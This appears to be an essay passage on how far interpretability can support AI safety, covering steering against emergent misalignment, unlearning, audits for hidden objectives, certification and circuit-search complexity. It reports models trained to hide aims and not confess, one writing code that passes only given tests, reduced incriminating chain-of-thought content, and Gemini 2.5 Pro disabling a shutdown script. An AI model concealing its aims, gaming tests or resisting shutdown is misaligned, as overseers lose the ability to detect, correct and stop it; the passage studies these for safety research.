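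So a very broad change in behaviour can depend on a few directions, but it does not depend on only one kind of part. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) applied the same method to latents whose activity had decreased. Many of these related to giving answers and advice. Raising one of them, which seemed to represent the usual assistant persona, brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Yet lowering many of the latents that were best at restoring good behaviour did little to cause bad behaviour. This looks more like a complex localization than a simple one, with some parts driving misalignment and others protecting against it.

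A direction that controls a trait may also affect other behaviour. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that persona directions are "gateway features", which give access to many computations already present in the weights and change behaviour in almost all contexts. This breadth makes persona directions powerful, but it also makes side effects more likely.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a possible case of this in a model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or careful, and used the differences in activations to find a small subspace. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding the subspace to the original model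 produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

However, removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach. If a model never learns to give bad advice in one area, it is less surprising that it does not become malicious in others. The experiment is good evidence that the subspace matters, but it does not show that developers could block the broad trait while still teaching a narrow behaviour they want.

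### Removing a capability

Removing a behaviour requires more decomposability than steering it does. A steering vector only has to outweigh the mechanisms behind the behaviour, whereas removal has to reach all of them, including any substitutes. In the networks that learned addition twice, deleting one copy left the other intact. Removal must also spare the mechanisms that other abilities use. When researchers used gradient routing to assign virology to particular neurons, deleting those neurons initially did even more damage on general text.

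Some capabilities may not be separate from others. To help with a chemical attack, a model might combine knowledge of chemistry, planning and clear writing, each of which has many harmless uses. Removing any of them would make the model less useful, and there might be no separate capability for chemical attacks to remove instead.

Nadaf tried to remove misalignment after training, but three different edits to the weights left the disposition in place. In the clearest case, about 97% of the activity pattern that carried the disposition formed again inside the subspace that the edit had cleared. An edit can therefore appear to work because it deletes a direction from some weights, while the rest of the network can still produce that direction. The DeepMind team also reports poor results from using sparse autoencoders for unlearning (making a model lose particular knowledge).

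Training a model to be separable from the start seems more promising, but developers then have to choose the capability in advance.

### Auditing for hidden aims

In a 2025 study at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a similar exercise and says that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively, though this does not establish that they needed them.

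AuditBench tests the tools more systematically. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

The investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised the rate to 58.0% without using activations. It used another AI model to write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text.

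Tools that used activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% when researchers had implanted the behaviour through documents describing it and had used the weaker of two methods to discourage confessions. The tools made almost no difference when the model had learned the behaviour from example conversations instead. With the stronger method, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one of the models, the investigator found it in only 1 of 16 attempts by talking to the model, but in 8 of 16 using sparse autoencoder latents, which pointed to regulation and criticism of government. Two tools that did not use activations did better, with 15 of 16. In another case, the latents correctly pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator did not work out that the model was writing code that passed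 only the given tests. Finding which parts of a model are active can therefore be much easier than inferring the model's aim from them.

These models may also make auditing look easier than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable subset of a model's representations. An aim that developed gradually during ordinary training could be spread much more widely. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found a correlation of 0.79 between how often test models verbalized an implanted bias and how often auditors found it without internal tools. Success in auditing games may therefore be better evidence of how openly a model expresses its aim than of how the network stores it.

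Wang and colleagues' toxic persona latent gives a better reason to examine a model's internals. In the models they studied, its activity distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes predicted misalignment before their tests of the models' answers showed any. They propose using such measurements as an early warning. This requires a trait to leave a recognizable trace in the network, but doesn't require a complete decomposition of it.

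Developers may need such methods more as written reasoning becomes less informative. Many models write out a chain of thought before answering, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The overview supports these claims with tests of behaviour and of the chain of thought, and reports no measurements of activations. OpenAI concludes that it is important to develop auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought". Better behavioural tests would also fit that description, so OpenAI is not necessarily endorsing interpretability.

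### Certifying that nothing dangerous is present

Olah's essay describes the most ambitious plan. He wanted to be able to make safety claims such as "a model will never lie". Testing cannot establish this, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Olah thought a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", so that researchers could go through a list of features instead of inputs. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said it would require solving superposition and making the methods work on large models.

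A complete list of features would not be enough if the features interact strongly. Two features might each be harmless but cause harm together, and a billion features form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Olah writes that researchers need features they can reason about independently, which assumes near-decomposability. He also hopes that features form families, such as curve detectors for different angles, so that people could understand many at once.

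One of Amodei's aims was more modest. He hoped for a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and said that Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most of them by 2027. Detecting most problems would not prove that none remained. But he also suggested that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Showing that all jailbreaks were blocked would require the kind of complete account that Olah described.

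His figures show how far apart the two goals are. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might have a billion or more. Suppose that researchers have found a random 3% of a model's features. If a hidden aim involves 100 features, the chance that they have found at least one is 95%, and one may be enough to expose it. If the aim involves a single feature, the chance is only 3%. And however many features researchers have checked, they cannot infer from this that the other 97% are harmless. (Real catalogues are not random samples, and rare features are probably the easiest to miss.)

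### What unexplained error does to each plan

Reconstruction error creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Let x̂ be a dictionary's reconstruction of an activation x, and let e = x − x̂ be what it leaves out. How much e matters depends on the plan:

- **Reading:** a probe trained on x itself uses the information in e too. Only a probe that sees nothing but the dictionary's latents would miss it.
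- **Steering:** researchers can add a vector to x without disturbing e. But they can't trace side effects that pass through e.
- **Removal:** deleting a feature from x̂ may leave a capability intact in e. Deleting e as well damages the rest of the model.
- **Auditing:** an aim can go unnoticed in e, but e does not undermine the discovery of an aim elsewhere.
- **Certification:** researchers would have to show that e is harmless on every input.

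Even a small error can be harmful. If a dictionary accounts for 99% of an activation's squared length, the error is still a tenth as long as the activation. The vectors that OpenAI used to restore good behaviour were 0.4 times as long as a typical activation, so this error would be a quarter of their length. It would probably have much less effect than those vectors, because an error is usually spread over many directions, but a certificate would also have to cover the cases where it isn't.

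Weight components have the same problem, because a certificate would also have to explain the leftover components in Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

### How hard it can be to find a circuit

Even with the right parts, finding the ones behind a behaviour may take too long. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which gives 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible sets of heads. If the heads' effects simply added up, researchers could avoid searching through these sets by measuring each head once and keeping the most helpful ones until they had recovered enough of the behaviour.

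Interactions can make the search much harder. Imagine a hospital that wants the smallest group of interpreters who together speak all its patients' languages. Mathematicians call this the set cover problem, and it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. One can build a network that poses the same problem, using the capped and threshold units from the discussion of additivity:

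1. One part stands for each interpreter, and sends a signal of 1 to a unit for every language that the interpreter speaks.
2. Each language unit adds up its signals but has a maximum output of 1, so one interpreter is enough.
3. The final unit is active only if all the language units are.

The smallest set of interpreter parts that keeps the final unit active corresponds to the smallest group of interpreters the hospital could hire. A method that finds the smallest circuit in any network would therefore also solve set cover.

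Certification requires deciding whether any input can trigger a dangerous output, which is also NP-hard in general. A network can represent any logical formula, so a general method for making this decision would also solve the satisfiability problem, which is to decide whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a given formula.

These results are about the worst possible networks, and trained ones may be much easier to analyze. If the 144 heads formed twelve groups of twelve, and each group did a separate part of the job without affecting the others, researchers could search one group at a time and check only 12 × 2¹² = 49,152 sets. Many safety plans also don't need the smallest circuit, since a warning system could still work if it monitored a few unnecessary heads.

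### Working without a complete account

The DeepMind team has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Its reasons include superposition, self-repair, persistent dictionary errors, and the added complexity of models that use tools over many steps. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Rob Wiblin in a July 2025 interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, that he did not see a realistic world in which interpretability provides the "robust guarantees" that some people want. He still thought a partial view of a model's concepts would be useful alongside other techniques.

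The team now recommends starting with the simplest method that might work. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and guessed that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. This tested a causal explanation without identifying any part of the network.

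*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows that complete reverse engineering may eventually succeed, but proposes judging it by its results on practical tasks. One commenter objected that choosing projects this way steers researchers away from important discoveries, whose uses are often impossible to predict. The objection matters most for certification, because researchers can improve probes, steering and audits one task at a time, but a certificate that covers 90% of a network does not rule out danger in the other 10%.
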